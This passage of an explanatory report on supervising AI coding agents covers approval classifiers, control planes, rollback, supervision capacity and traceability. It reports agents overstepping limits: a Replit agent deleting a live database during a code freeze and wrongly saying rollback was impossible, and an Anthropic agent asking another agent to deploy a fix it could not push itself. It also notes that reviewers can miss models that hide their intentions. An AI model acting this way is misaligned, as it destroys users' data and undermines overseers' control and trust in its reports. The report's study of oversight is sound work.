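Anthropic has a stake in this result, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system. These two facts don't explain the decline over a session as easily. If engineers did no better than these testers, *r* in the earlier rule for asking would be 0.136 instead of 0.6, and reviewing the database migration that had no backup would save about $380 on average, not $1,680.

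Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets about one in nine through. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of selected attacks through hostile text, but their testers also found ways to mislead it. They caution that Auto-review is not a guarantee and offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

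A test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much the reviewer adds. In Codex with full access, 19% of attacks through hostile text succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 6% in Auto-review mode, which also keeps the sandbox. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with the checks switched off, so the models themselves account for most of Claude's result. (OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.)

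### A control plane made of ordinary code

Madatha, who works at the software company Happiest Minds Technologies, argues that the controls should be code that people can test rather than a classifier, because a component whose behaviour varies cannot be trusted to control another such component. Madatha's design, Rel(AI)Build, is a control plane, a layer of software above existing coding agents that determines what they may do and when a piece of work may move on.

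The work passes through seven phases: specification, design, implementation, testing, review, security and finalisation. It has four human gates, where a person approves the specification, the design, the result before release, and the final merge.

For the order limit, an engineer would first approve a specification with separate acceptance criteria, such as refusing a client's 101st order within an hour. The control plane stores a hash of the approved text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. After the engineer approves the design, agents write, test and review the code. No phase can start until the previous one has ended. A phase in which agents wrote files cannot end until a security scan of the new lines finds no problems, and some phases also require a record that a particular specialist agent took part. If three automatic attempts at a repair fail, the system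 calls a person.

When a reviewer rejects the work, the control plane records who rejected it and when, and sends it back to the start of the phase under review. The agents get three new repair attempts, because the rejection counts as a new mandate. The work goes back no further than that phase, so a reviewer who discovers just before release that the specification was wrong would apparently have to reopen it some other way. This seems a weakness, since late reviews often find such mistakes.

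All of these steps go into an append-only log. Each entry includes a hash of its content, so a verification program can detect altered entries. Madatha calls the log hash-chained, but the published check compares each entry only with its own hash, so it would detect altered entries more reliably than missing ones. Madatha concedes that the integrity controls do not protect against an attacker with privileged access to the developer's machine.

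The most important limit concerns files outside the approved task. The agent itself has to report which files it changed for which acceptance criterion. A later check compares this report with the actual changes and raises a warning if the agent edited anything else without reporting it. The control plane therefore detects the edit but doesn't prevent it. This may be good enough for source code, because the warning should arrive before the merge. It would be too late for a settings file that a running system reads immediately.

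Enforcement also depends on the agent program underneath. In Claude Code and Cursor, the control plane installs hooks that screen shell commands before they run. Several other programs, including Codex and Kiro, do little or nothing to enforce the list of permitted tools in an agent's definition, although Codex has its own sandbox.

Madatha tested the design on 237 agent definitions and deliberately broke its rules. The design caught all 10 cases of tampering with a definition, all 15 agents that claimed tools above their permission level, and all 20 forbidden commands. Madatha acknowledges that this confirms only that the detectors recognise inputs made to trigger them. The paper follows one project, with 26 acceptance criteria, through the phases. The control plane blocked that project's merge because one criterion had code but no recorded test. Madatha has not measured how much time the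 gates take or whether teams that use them release fewer faults.

The argument against classifiers also applies to human approval, because people's judgement varies too. Rel(AI)Build can guarantee that somebody approved the work at four points, but not that they would have noticed a fault. Its advantage is probably that people make four decisions about whole pieces of work, which they appear to scrutinise more than single commands. A company could also combine the approaches, using fixed code to block the worst actions and a classifier to judge the rest.

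### Stopping an agent

An engineer can usually interrupt an agent at any moment, if she notices that something is wrong. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people come to rely on interrupting as they gain experience. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic doubts that relying on interruptions will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

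Some stops are automatic. Auto-review ends a run after repeated denials, partly to discourage the agent from searching for a request that the reviewer will accept. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run, however, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. A team that runs agents overnight should know whether repeated denials will end the run.

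A budget is another automatic stop. It limits the time, money or number of attempts an agent may use, and a program ends the run when the limit is reached. Rel(AI)Build's cap of three repairs is a budget, which teams can set anywhere from one to five. Madatha bases the cap on research showing that language models get much worse at fixing a fault after two or three attempts. Budgets work well against an agent that keeps repeating the same failing repair, but they are little help against a quick mistake such as deleting a database, which takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

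Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave the system in an inconsistent state. If an engineer interrupts a database migration, some records may be in the new format and others in the old. An emergency stop is therefore of limited use without a way to restore the earlier state.

### Undoing the work

The quickest way to undo an agent's changes is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of files from an earlier moment. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user request and keeps the 100 most recent in a session. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. But according to Anthropic, checkpoints usually leave out several kinds of changes, including those the agent makes to files through shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of its task. They also exclude files on remote machines. Checkpoints therefore work best for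 one agent in one folder and cover much less of the work on a workbench with many agents.

Version control covers more, because it keeps every committed version of the code, regardless of who or what wrote it. OpenAI advises engineers to give Codex a separate branch, hand over the task with no uncommitted changes of their own, and commit often so that they can go back in small steps. The history also needs protection. Codex's default sandbox makes it read-only, and Claude Code's classifier blocks commands that would overwrite shared history or discard uncommitted work.

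Version control does not restore a customer database, though. A company needs backups for that, and a separate test system where agents can make mistakes without damaging real data. The test system also needs separate credentials. If the shop's agent works on a copy of the order database but has a password that also opens the real one, one wrong address is enough to connect it to the real database.

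Some effects can't be undone. The shop can't recall an email to ten thousand customers, and once a password is public, it can only replace the password and check who used it. For such actions, the last useful control comes immediately before the effect. Koch proposes that a workbench check the authorisation again at that point, before it merges or deploys code, installs software on a device or sends a circuit board to be manufactured. A genuine approval may refer to an older version of the brake controller's software. Koch also points out that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown, so an agent should then find out what happened before it tries again.

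### Access rights in three incidents

Replit made the coding agent in Ghanem's example, which deleted a live database despite a code freeze. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then reported that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

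The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to violate it. Replit's separation of the databases removes that access. The mistaken statement about the rollback is a reason to test recovery in advance rather than rely on what the agent says is possible.

The second case is more contested. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon disputed this account, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that Kiro requests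 authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the incident affected only one service, a tool for analysing costs, in one region of China. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Amazon is right that the permissions were the immediate fault, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the agent. A person with the same permissions might also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate before doing so on a live system, and companies have long relied on that hesitation when they grant broad permissions. An agent that works under an engineer's account has the same permissions but may not be as cautious. It should have its own account with narrower permissions, and the second approval should apply whether a person or an agent makes the change.

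Limiting an agent's account permissions may not be enough if the agent can ask others for help. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes such a case in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An Anthropic agent that investigates faults in live systems can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot deploy a fix. After an upgrade to its model, the agent, on its own initiative, used Slack to ask another agent that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton now counts access to other agents as part of an agent's own access rights.

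## How many agents can one engineer direct?

Gates and stop buttons work only if someone is paying enough attention to use them. The more agents an engineer runs at once, the less attention she has for each, and beyond some number she just collects their results without supervising them. Research on people who control several robots or drones offers a way to estimate that number, although the theory fits coding agents imperfectly.

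### From autopilots to coding agents

Besides the levels of automation, Sheridan described supervisory control, which is what a person does while a machine carries out a task. The description was based on systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the outcome. After intervening, the supervisor can return to teaching and give new commands. They also use the lessons from a finished job to plan the next one.

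*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this account fits coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, with their usual agents. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise such work. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

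An engineer adding the online shop's order limit might start in Plan, where she writes down the goal, the boundaries and the criteria for success, often revising the text several times with an AI's help. The agent can work directly from this text, so Sheridan's first teaching step becomes part of planning. While the agent works, she alternates between Monitor and Wait. If she sees that it has misunderstood the task, she stops it and returns to Plan. Otherwise, she moves to Review when it finishes. If she then finds that the limit wrongly counts cancelled orders, she can send the agent a correction (Teach), which leads back to Monitor or Wait, or change the code herself (Manual Fix), which leads directly back to Review. Finally, she may add a rule about cancelled orders to the instruction file for later agents (Update Assets).

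The time an engineer spends waiting for an agent matters most for how many agents they can direct, because they can use it to start others. Some participants did this, while one worked on something else or watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments. Developers in these threads struggled to keep agents on the intended task, to get code that was good as well as working, and to understand code they had not written. They coped by planning more carefully, having other agents do some of the monitoring and review, and turning repeated corrections into tests, hooks or written instructions. In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about Review and only 73 about Monitor. This may mean supervision now happens mostly after the agent has finished, but forum posts are a poor measure of how people spend their time.

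The framework describes how developers supervise but doesn't show which approach catches more mistakes. Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the result.

### Separate environments for people and agents

*Agentic Software Engineering* proposes a workbench for this kind of supervision. People work in an Agent Command Environment, where they set goals, coordinate agents, track costs and handle an inbox of requests. Agents work in an Agent Execution Environment, built for fast, parallel computation. Structured files under version control replace informal chat as the link between the two.

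The engineer provides a briefing, a description of the workflow and a guide to good practice. If an agent meets an ambiguity or a difficult trade-off, it sends a Consultation Request Pack. For the order limit, the agent might ask whether two branches of the same client share one allowance. When the agent considers the change finished, it sends the evidence for accepting it in a Merge-Readiness Pack. The engineer's answer to either pack becomes a Version Controlled Resolution, so a colleague can later look up the question and the decision.

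The inbox is meant to collect everything that needs a decision, so that the engineer doesn't have to watch the agents. This relies on agents recognising when to ask, and in Pochampally's experiment they asked less often when they had to act than when they only had to judge.

The paper presents this design as a vision, without a tested system. Microsoft Research has since built and tested a tool that resembles part of the command environment. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 14 people at their organisation who regularly run several agents. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. All 14 found the coordination demanding, and they most consistently overlooked agents' questions and errors. The resulting tool has a planning view that warns when two tasks would change the same file, a log that summarises each session, and a dashboard on which an agent's card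 blinks when the agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. With the tool, they completed 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2.

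Participants' sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3. Neither that change nor the change in how well they thought their interventions redirected the agents was statistically significant. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, but the tool seems to have helped participants keep up with the agents more than direct them. The tasks left out code review and merging, so the experiment supports something like the inbox but doesn't test Merge-Readiness Packs.

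### The fan-out formula

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. For agents, the formula is

number of agents = (time an agent can work unattended / time each interaction takes) + 1

If an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 4 minutes, one engineer can direct 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent works alone, she has time for one interaction with each of the other five before she has to return to the first.

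If each agent takes up a sixth of an engineer's time, six agents would keep her busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the engineer busy 67% of the time, and five would keep her busy 83%.

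Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. An agent may wait because the engineer is busy with another agent, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The table uses invented times, in minutes, to show how quickly the number of agents she can direct falls.

| Situation | Unattended | Interaction | Waiting | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal case | 20 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
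| She needs 2 minutes to recall each task | 20 | 6 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Agents also wait 4 minutes for her | 20 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| They also go wrong after 15 minutes | 15 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |

The last row reflects the definition of unattended time, which ends when the work is no longer good enough, even if the agent keeps going. An agent that misreads the specification after 15 minutes and continues for another hour has an unattended time of 15 minutes. Correcting the mistake would also lengthen the interaction, but the table doesn't include that extra time.

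In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so these percentages are rough.

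One version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. An engineer's dashboard could have the same effect if it gives too much advice.

The formula also assumes that an interaction takes the same time however long the agent has worked. With four-hour runs, one engineer could then direct 61 agents, which is unrealistic because each agent would leave her four hours of work to check. Suppose each interaction takes two minutes plus one minute for every ten minutes of the agent's work. She could still direct six agents with 20-minute runs, but only about ten with four-hour runs, and no more than eleven with runs of any length. To direct more, she would have to check the work faster or check less of it.

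Coding agents also differ from the identical, independent vehicles in the drone experiment because they may edit the same files. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Even for robots, the number one person can direct depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an early study of simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and that some other tasks have no such plateau. Researchers still use the formula as a starting point. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment. It allowed five seconds for regaining awareness before taking manual control, which is less time than an engineer will need when returning to a half-finished database migration.

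Adding agents may not be worthwhile even when the engineer has enough attention to direct them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared an agent working alone with one that could delegate to copies of itself. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation improved the results slightly but cost three to four times as much. At equal cost, it gave no advantage.

### What users do with their attention

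The best data on attention come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An unattended time of 20 minutes was therefore rare at the start of 2026, though models have since become more capable.

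People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

Users rarely refuse Claude Code's permission requests. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

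People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among actions taken through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and warns that Claude tends to overestimate human involvement. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step becomes less practical.

### Habituation or well-founded trust?

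Anthropic has interpreted such figures in different ways. In February 2026, it took the increase in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and step in when it matters. In August, when it made automatic review the default, it argued that a 97% approval rate for permission requests suggests many people approve requests without reading them. Both interpretations could be true, since a user may ignore prompts and still watch the overall direction of the work.

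An approval rate alone is not conclusive, but there is some evidence for trust. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people have good reason to step in less. Experienced users interrupt more often, but this is weak evidence of vigilance. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and Anthropic notes that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

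The strongest evidence for habituation is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The commands were clearly dangerous throughout, so better behaviour by the agent cannot explain the decline. Trust may still have contributed, because someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has reason to expect another. That expectation saves time on ordinary commands but makes people more likely to miss the rare one that deletes a database.

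Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months. They followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests in public projects, across 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

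Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who trusted the agents would approve more but inspect just as carefully. This conclusion seems premature, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and all four main agents in the study received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

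People may approve some commands because the approval prompt doesn't tell them enough, rather than out of habit or trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command whose effect the prompt did not show. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood what they could see and review but were much less sure what agents did out of view.

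To separate the readings, a company could keep planting comparable faults in an engineer's queue for several months. If her approval rate rises while the share of faults she catches stays the same, her trust is well founded. If the share falls, she is paying less attention, whatever her reasons. To judge her interruptions, the company would need to record which runs went wrong, whether she stopped them and how long that took. Interrupting 9% of runs is excellent if those were the only runs that went wrong, and poor if 30% went wrong.

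The current evidence favours habituation for single permission requests. For the supervision of whole tasks, it is too thin to favour either reading.

### Asking less often and at better moments

One remedy is to batch questions. If an engineer needs two minutes to recall a task and one minute to answer each question about it, answering three questions separately takes nine minutes, while answering them together takes five. But while the questions accumulate, the agent has to wait, guess or work on something else, so batching suits questions about details better than questions about the basic design. ParallelPilot doesn't provide evidence for batching, because its dashboard showed questions as they arose.

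Another remedy is to rank requests by risk and show people only the most serious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. Suppose 8 of 100 actions are bad, and 5 of those are among the ten that look riskiest. A reviewer who sees all 100 and catches 10% of the bad ones stops about one, while a reviewer who sees only those ten and catches 60% of the bad ones stops three. These numbers are invented, and the paper's results come from a model rather than a study of people. This approach also depends on a good ranking, because no one reviews the bad actions left out, such as the other three in this example.

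Engineers could also write rules in advance for what needs their attention, but these rules may not work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Salerno and colleagues report that rules people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. The tasks were not software development, and an engineering team would probably write better rules than someone new to the assistant. But the team should test its rules on past incidents before relying on them.

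Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as a workbench does when it offers "always allow" after the tenth approval. Those approvals may only show that someone was tired. They suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, which should save the engineer from rejecting five variants of the same bad idea.

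The most promising remedy is probably for agents to ask for approval between phases, such as after the plan and before the merge, since people seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands. Some developers in the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied reported that a thorough plan let agents run for days, though people whose agents failed may have been less keen to post. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, but it did not measure how many errors they caught.

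Fewer checkpoints lengthen both the unattended time and each interaction in the fan-out formula, so an engineer may gain fewer agents than the longer unattended time alone suggests. A mistake made just after a checkpoint also has longer to spread. A team could start with two or three agents per engineer, plant a few faults, and add another agent only as long as the engineer keeps catching them.

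## How is a change traced from requirement to release?

An engineer who directs several agents sees little of their work while it happens. Before she approves a merge, she needs to know what each change was for and what else it might affect, and a colleague may need the same information months later. Trace links are the usual way to provide it.

### Links in both directions

An engineer can follow trace links forward from a requirement to its design, code and tests, or backward from a function or failed test to the requirement that explains why it exists. In the open-source tool jamb, for example, developers mark each test with the requirement it checks, and detailed requirements link to the more general needs behind them.

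Once the links exist, a program can list the gaps. In the online shop, the rule that cancelled orders don't count towards the limit may have no test. Some code may also have no requirement, such as an abandoned experiment or a feature that an agent added without being asked. Coverage figures summarise these gaps, but they are easy to overrate because a link to a test that checks almost nothing counts as much as a link to a good one.

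Impact analysis uses the same links to estimate what a change would affect before anyone makes it. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that the functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require this analysis, and that nearly 65% of practitioners consider managing requirement changes a significant challenge.

Tracing a change is difficult partly because many links between requirements and code are missing or outdated. Developers should update these links whenever they add or restructure code, but they often postpone this or never do it, according to *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026). Agents make the problem worse because their code usually comes without links and their pull request descriptions don't always match the changes.

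### Suspect links

A tool can at least warn people that a link may no longer hold. IBM's *Link validity* describes how the company's requirements and test software does this. If someone changes the content of a requirement or of the test that checks it, the software marks the link between them as suspect. A person then decides whether the test still fits the requirement and sets the link to valid or invalid. Other changes, such as giving a requirement a higher priority, don't affect the link's status.

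Suspect marks spread one step at a time. In IBM's example, an engineer changes a customer-level requirement, and its link to a system requirement becomes suspect. The links from the system requirement to its two tests become suspect only after she rewrites that requirement as well. This avoids warnings about tests that may never need to change, but she needs an impact analysis to see the full extent of the work at the start.

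Administrators can also let the software set a test's links to valid when someone approves the test. This saves time, but the approval then covers links the reviewer may not have looked at. Letting agents clear suspect marks would be worse, because those marks exist to get a person's judgement.

### Two different records

Trace links show how artefacts relate to each other. A production history records which agent wrote an artefact such as a test, with which model and prompt, and what the agent had read beforehand. People call both traceability, but trace links help an engineer find what is missing or affected, while a production history helps her find out why a test has an odd threshold, or which other changes came from the same faulty prompt.

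Having one doesn't guarantee the other. A team may keep a complete log of the session in which an agent wrote a test and still not know which requirement the test checks. Another team may have linked every requirement to a test without knowing which tests an agent wrote. (Whether either record shows that a person made a decision is a separate matter.)

### Bosch's system

Bosch's system keeps both records together. It stores the engineering material as a property graph, a network whose nodes are artefacts and whose labelled connections describe how the artefacts relate. Both nodes and connections can carry details such as a version number.

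When a customer's specification arrives, the system compares it with the platform baseline to find what the platform already covers. It then follows the graph to the functions and parts of the architecture that the new requirements affect. Specialised agents receive the follow-up work, from detailed requirements to tests. At Bosch's current level of delegated authority, engineers decide what to accept.

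According to Milchevski, every finding or proposal comes with a trail of the relevant artefact fragments, engineering rules, prompts, model outputs, tool calls and graph relations that the system used. Milchevski calls this trail reproducible. A reviewer can retrace the steps from it, but sending the same prompt to the model again may produce a different answer. Milchevski does not report how often the graph misses an affected artefact.

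Siemens, which sells engineering software, describes a similar process in *End-to-end automation & agentic workflows*. In its scenario, when a requirement changes, the software collects the affected components, linked tests, simulation settings and current parts list. The software drafts the updates and engineers approve them.

### A shorter limit for the brake controller

Suppose a customer shortens the brake controller's response limit from 150 to 120 milliseconds, measured from the pedal signal to the first braking pressure. This invented example follows the steps Milchevski describes.

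The graph leads from the requirement to one design element, a timing budget. The budget allows 50 milliseconds for filtering the pedal signal, 60 for calculating the pressure and 40 for the valve. Two functions do the filtering and the calculation. Five tests depend on all this. Three measure the whole response, one checks that the filter removes electrical noise, and one checks the calculated pressure.

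| Artefact | Current state | Agents' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing budget | 50 + 60 + 40 = 150 ms | 30 + 50 + 40 = 120 ms |
| Filter function | Takes up to 50 ms | Use fewer samples |
| Pressure function | Takes up to 60 ms | Simplify the calculation |
| Three response tests | Assert 150 ms | Assert 120 ms |
| Noise test | Has no time limit | Keep and run again |
| Pressure test | Has no time limit | Keep and run again |

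If the current software responds in 140 milliseconds, all five tests still pass, although the software now violates the requirement. A gate that checks only test results would let the software through. Once an agent corrects the three response tests, they fail until someone makes the software faster, which is what the engineer wants.

The noise test also matters because a filter that uses fewer samples may let more noise through. A text search for "150" would miss this test because it doesn't mention the limit, but the graph finds it through its link to the filter.

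The graph can miss affected artefacts too. Another component might contain a fault monitor that raises an alarm after 150 milliseconds. If nobody linked the monitor to the requirement, the impact analysis leaves it out, and the list of affected artefacts does not show that anything is missing. The text search would have helped here, so both are worth running.

### From the merged code to the car

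After the merge, a build system turns the source code into the program that runs in the car. Build provenance is a record of how the program was built, including its source, build system and components. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for producing and checking such records. Researchers at NYU developed in-toto, a framework that provides signed statements about the steps in this process. A recipient can use these statements to check that the software came from the expected steps.

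SLSA illustrates the need for build provenance with the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. Neither source code review nor tracing requirements to source catches this kind of attack. SLSA's higher levels make provenance harder to forge. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which addresses threats during the writing, review and management of source code (SLSA, 2025).

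For the brake controller, provenance can show that the program in the car came from the approved version of the code, but not that the brakes respond within 120 milliseconds. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope, and Koch warns against automatically treating a signed record as proof that the software meets a requirement. Kainan and Hershman point out that SPDX and CycloneDX, the standard formats for listing a program's components, don't record which agent session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

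### Saved conversations

Engineers and agents settle many decisions in conversation, but an ordinary commit leaves the conversation out. Zed, which makes a code editor, is building a version control system called DeltaDB that keeps the conversation with the code. Git, the standard system, saves a snapshot at each commit. DeltaDB also records every edit between commits, next to the message that led to it, according to Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* (2026). An engineer can select a line of code and open the conversation that produced it, along with any later ones that touched it. She can also go from an old conversation to the code as it was then or as it is now.

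The first application built on DeltaDB entered private beta in August 2026. According to Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026), it works with a team's existing Git repository and shows full transcripts. Zed has not yet given evidence that reviewers who use these features catch more mistakes.

It is not obvious how much of the conversation with an agent to attach to a line of code. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools. Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line to a whole agent session and show a summary, but a session may cover many unrelated tasks. PromptTrace links the line to a single prompt, which may be just "go ahead". The paper's own tool, also called Tracybot, combines the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it. For Claude Code and Codex, it includes at most five planning prompts, so it could leave out a decision from the start of a long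 discussion.

Tracybot still attributes a line to the agent after a person edits it, provided the text stays similar enough. That makes sense for formatting, but the tool could also credit the agent when someone changes 150 to 120 in a long line, even though that number is the part that matters most. Of 24 people surveyed, 21 gave Tracybot's grouping of prompts at least four out of six for clarity, but they judged it from screenshots and hadn't used the tool.

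### How well language models find trace links

Because agents rarely leave trace links, researchers have tried using language models to reconstruct them. They measure precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that the model finds. Recall usually matters more, since an engineer can reject a wrong link but won't notice a missing one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on three Java systems: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (aerospace). Of the 46,822 possible pairs of a requirement and a file in these systems, 987 are true links. One method first retrieves the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, then asks the model about each. The other methods give the model the whole code base. In the debate method, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides.

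The counts below are totals for the three systems, while the percentages are averages across them.

| Method | Links proposed | Correct | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 961 | 401 | 586 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Whole code base, cautious prompt | 1,173 | 473 | 514 | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Whole code base, broad prompt | 4,759 | 788 | 199 | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Debate, broad prompt | 3,062 | 682 | 305 | 24.5% | 71.0% |

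Retrieval does badly when the requirement and the code use different words. Six files in eTour help handle a tourist's feedback on a site, and retrieval-based methods found only the two whose wording resembled the requirement. In Dronology, the retrieval step discarded 217 of the 393 true links before they reached the model.

If checking a link takes one minute, an engineer would need about 79 hours to check the broad prompt's proposals and 51 to check the debate's. The debate saves 28 hours but loses 106 correct links. That trade-off may be acceptable for an online shop, but probably not for a brake controller. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but GPT-5 may have seen these well-known public benchmarks in training, which could have inflated its results.

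Earlier experiments had similar problems with recall. *TraceLLM* (2026) reached about 60 to 70% recall and concluded that this was too low to do without human oversight. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), precision was high but recall ranged from 47% to 75%, and models sometimes linked to code outside the files they had received.

A company usually can't tell how its own tool compares with these figures. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports no recall for its test on real project data, because no complete set of true links existed. A team could roughly estimate its tool's recall by tracing thirty requirements by hand and comparing the results with the tool's links. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all such methods work after the fact, and proposes building trace links into the structure of the code instead.

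Results for impact analysis look better, but the task is narrower. In *DRILS*, Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026) worked with General Motors on three automotive specifications. Two models proposed which requirements a change would affect, and a third made the final selection. Average recall was 87.1% and precision 76.3%. Giving the models a graph of dependencies between requirements raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 77% to 81%. But the largest specification had only 67 requirements, and DRILS does not trace the effects into code or tests.

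Trace links can also improve the agents' own work. In *RepoTrace*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents given a series of new requirements in the same code base. In failed rounds after the first, 55% of the agents' changes to source files were in files that a human-written solution left alone. Some of these changes may have been reasonable alternatives, but others did damage. One agent rewrote a shared file and lost an existing validation command. When Liu and colleagues gave agents a map from requirements to code before each change, the share of rounds that passed every test rose from about 16% to 37% in one setup, and errors in previously working functions fell by 57%.

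### Plausible links that are wrong

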